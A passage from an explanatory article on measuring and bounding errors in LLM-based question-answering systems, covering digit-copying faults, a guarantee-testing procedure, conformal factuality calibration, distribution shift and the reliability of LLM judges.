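The model sometimes changed digits when it described a result. One query returned 2,158,897 arrests, and the answer gave 2,158,806. Rao and colleagues looked at all 849 answers where the query had returned a single whole number of at least 1,000, and only 399 repeated the number exactly.

The fault disappeared partway through the experiment. In all the simple agent's runs and the first seven of the fuller agent's, between 17% and 21% of these answers were exact. From the fuller agent's eighth run onward, all 289 were exact. The researchers had not changed the code. The company hosting the model may have changed how it ran, but the researchers could not confirm this.

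With the rules in its prompt, the simple agent copied the number exactly in 71 of 341 answers, or 21%. Multiplying this by the share of right results gives a rough estimate of how often a user would have received the right number:

0.922 × 0.21 ≈ 0.19

So a system whose queries were right more than nine times out of ten may have given the right number only about one time in five. Placeholders filled by code would have prevented these copying errors.

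The multiplication assumes that query errors and copying errors are independent. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that hold without this assumption. The chance that every step is right is at most the success rate of the weakest step, and at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates. Here the error rates are 0.078 and 0.79, so the estimate becomes a range from 13% (1 − 0.078 − 0.79) to 21% (1 − 0.79).

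Both calculations also mix two sets of questions, since the 92.2% covers all 96 and the 21% covers only those whose result is a large single number. The simple agent got every easy question right with these prompts. Many questions that ask for one count were probably easy, so the true figure for them may be close to 21%.

Small error rates also add up over many steps, just as they do over the many claims in a long answer.

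The study is also limited to one model, one database and questions that the researchers wrote themselves. They added both safeguards together and never tested the retry loop without the filter. They also ran the simple agent first, so whatever changed the copying may have affected the fuller agent's queries too. Their comparison ignored row order, so a ranking in the wrong order could count as right. When a result didn't match the reference, another model judged whether it was equivalent. Without that judge, the simple agent's accuracy with the rules would have been between 77% and 84%, depending on the prompt.

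### A test procedure

A builder can start by writing each guarantee in the form "every X is Y, provided Z" and then try to make each condition Z fail.

| Every X is Y | Provided Z | A test that tries to break Z |
|---|---|---|
| Every output fits the schema | Generation reaches the end token | Ask for an answer longer than the token limit |
| Every quotation appears in the source | The search requires an exact match | Delete "not" from the middle of a real quotation and submit it |
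| Every number comes from a stored field | The scan catches every number the model types | Submit a draft containing "twelve" or "half" |
| Every answer follows a successful lookup | The log doesn't count placeholders as successes | Make the tool return "[REDACTED]" |
| Every query leaves the data unchanged | The database account can't call functions that write | Call such a function from that account |

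Most of these tests don't need the model. The builder can feed handwritten outputs into the checking code, which makes it easy to test for errors that the model might produce only once in a thousand answers.

Each step without a guarantee needs a measured error rate. Paired requests can reveal when the system chooses between interpretations without saying so, and planted words can show whether it chooses citations by surface wording. People have to check a sample of answers to see whether the sources support them and whether they omit anything important.

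It helps to test each step twice, once with correct inputs prepared by hand and once with the previous step's actual output. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that a success rate measured on separate inputs may not hold for inputs from earlier steps. If a step does well only on the handmade inputs, it can't handle the errors in the previous step's output.

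The builder should also record where each failure begins. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) sorted 240 test sequences from a multi-step system. Only 17 succeeded. In 143 of the failures, the output broke a format rule, and in another 71, the system detected that its evidence was damaged but didn't recover. The overall failure rate of 93% doesn't distinguish between these problems, and a stricter format would fix only the first.

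Every filter and every rule for abstaining also needs a test with valid questions, phrased in as many ways as real users phrase them. The sample has to be fairly large. Dastidar's company tested its own system on 100 valid questions and found no wrongful rejections, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.6%. Showing by the same standard that the rate is below 1% would take about 370 questions with no rejections.

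The builder should repeat the tests whenever the model or its settings change. Providers don't always announce such changes, so it helps to run a small fixed set of questions every day. In Chicago, a daily comparison of the digits in the answers with the digits in the results would have revealed the copying fault and shown when it disappeared. When comparing two versions of a system, the builder should alternate their runs, so that a change at the provider affects both.

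### Bounding errors that code can't prevent

No program can ensure that every claim has support, but conformal methods can limit how often an answer with an unsupported claim reaches a user. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) proposed removing a model's least reliable claims until the error rate meets a chosen target. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied this method for systems that answer from reference texts. It works as follows:

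1. The builder collects calibration questions that resemble those users will ask, runs the system on them, and splits each answer into claims.
2. Software scores each claim by how well the source seems to support it, for example with an entailment model.
3. People, or a model whose judgements people have checked, label each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. Software finds the lowest score threshold that meets the target error rate.
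5. For each new answer, the system deletes every claim that doesn't score above the threshold.

A simple rule for the fourth step appears in *CARE* (2026), which applies it to medical summaries. Let n be the number of calibration questions, α the target error rate and λ the threshold. Let Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if answer i still contains an unsupported claim at that threshold, and 0 otherwise. The software picks the lowest λ for which

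(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose a builder has 99 calibration questions and a target of 5%.

| Threshold | Answers with an unsupported claim left | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2% |

The system uses a threshold of 0.8. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next user's question, which the rule counts as an error to be safe. This guarantees that, on average, no more than 5% of new answers will contain an unsupported claim, though nobody can tell which ones. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, because poor scores only raise the threshold and make the system delete more claims.

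The calibration set can't be very small. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calibrates on 30 questions. With a 5% target, that allows no errors, since a single error already gives (1 + 1) / 31, or about 6.5%.

Deleting claims can leave nothing to show the user, and an empty answer counts as free of errors. If half the answers are empty, an overall error rate of 5% could mean that 10% of the answers users see contain errors. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often led to empty answers.

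A builder can instead set a target error rate, α, for only the answers the system gives. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows how many questions the system must then decline. If a share μ of its answers would be wrong when it declines nothing, it must decline at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all questions, even if it declines only those it would get wrong. A large model that extracted names from news text had an error rate of 24%, so it would have to decline at least 15.6% of its inputs to reach 10%. A much smaller model with an error rate of 42% would have to decline at least 35.6%. A builder can do this calculation before calibrating anything.

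Bounding each step separately doesn't bound the whole system. If three independent steps each stay within their limits 90% of the time, all three will do so only 72.9% of the time. In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) solves this by calibrating on each question's worst score across the steps. With a 90% target, all three steps of a test system stayed within their limits for 96.4% of inputs, compared with 86.5% when Kotte calibrated each step separately.

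### When new questions differ from the calibration set

The guarantee holds only if calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning they are as alike as if they had been split at random from one pool. If they aren't, the real error rate can be far above the target.

Chen and colleagues set a threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from the small model Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers fell below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set fixed this drop but left many more answers empty.

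When Kotte calibrated systems on one dataset and used them on another, they missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. The new datasets were hard, with error rates of at least 40% against a target of 10%. In *PASC*, by contrast, thresholds set on news text still met the target on Twitter posts and Wikipedia articles, because they were stricter than necessary.

A bound can fail even if the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models, changing only the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the precision of the model's stored numbers. For each multiple-choice question, the method returned a set of options meant to include the right one 90% of the time. On one hard benchmark, the set included the right option 90.2% of the time when the settings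 matched those used for calibration. When they didn't match, the rate averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case. On a set of phone commands, the average effect was only a few percentage points.

The provider often controls these settings. A conformal bound therefore has its own condition Z, which is that new questions resemble the calibration questions and the provider runs the model the same way. The builder should recalibrate whenever either changes.

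### How far to trust a model as judge

Testing and calibration both require labeled answers, and builders often use another model to label them. In the Chicago study, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 676 results that differed from the reference and accepted 459. This added 12 percentage points to overall accuracy, but nobody checked the model's decisions.

Judges can do well on narrow comparisons. In *SimXAI* (2026), a model agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether an answer matched a tool's output. *Averaging Bias* reports that the best of its judges disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, and the weakest on up to 28.6%.

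Simple agreement can be misleading, because a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time if 95% of the answers are right. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) measured kappa for GPT-4o mini, which a company was already using as a judge. It scored 0.42 on 200 random cases and 0.04 on 234 harder ones, where it rejected 77.1% of the correct queries. It often rejected a query because the result included the codes "E" and "z", treating only A to D as valid.

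Stronger judges did much better. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7 reached a kappa of 0.94 and 0.93 on the random cases, and 0.72 and 0.71 on the harder ones. When three of the stronger judges had to agree, and a person decided the cases where they didn't, kappa on the harder cases rose to 0.79. But that figure excludes the 10% of cases on which the judges disagreed. Pairing the original judge with a stronger one gave worse results than using the stronger one alone.

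A judge can also get the average right while disagreeing with people about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave a policy chatbot's answers an average of 1.67 out of 2 for staying within the source, and people gave them 1.63. But agreement on individual answers, measured by kappa, was only 0.40 for staying within the source and 0.14 for correctness. Such a judge may be good enough to compare averages but not to decide which answers to release.

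The judge's criterion may also be wrong for the system. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied RAGAS, a common faithfulness metric, to 20 answers to questions that the documents only partly covered. The metric marked all 20 as flawed, including five that the author considered clean, because it counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Tuning a system to this metric would penalize abstaining.

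If people label some of the same answers, the builder can correct the judge's average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and p the share of all answers that it accepts. Then

true accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

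If q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and the judge accepts 84% of a system's answers, the system's true accuracy is 90%. The same judge would accept 66% of answers from a system with a true accuracy of 60%, so a 30-point difference in accuracy would appear as an 18-point difference in acceptance rates.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 human labels to narrow the uncertainty to less than 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable with few labels and can't make up for a poor judge. If the system rarely makes errors, there may be too few wrong answers to estimate q₀. A builder can create more by planting contradictions in the source passages, a method that *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) uses to test judges.

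Human-written references can be wrong too, as many of BIRD's reference queries are, so when a judge and a reference disagree, a person should check both.
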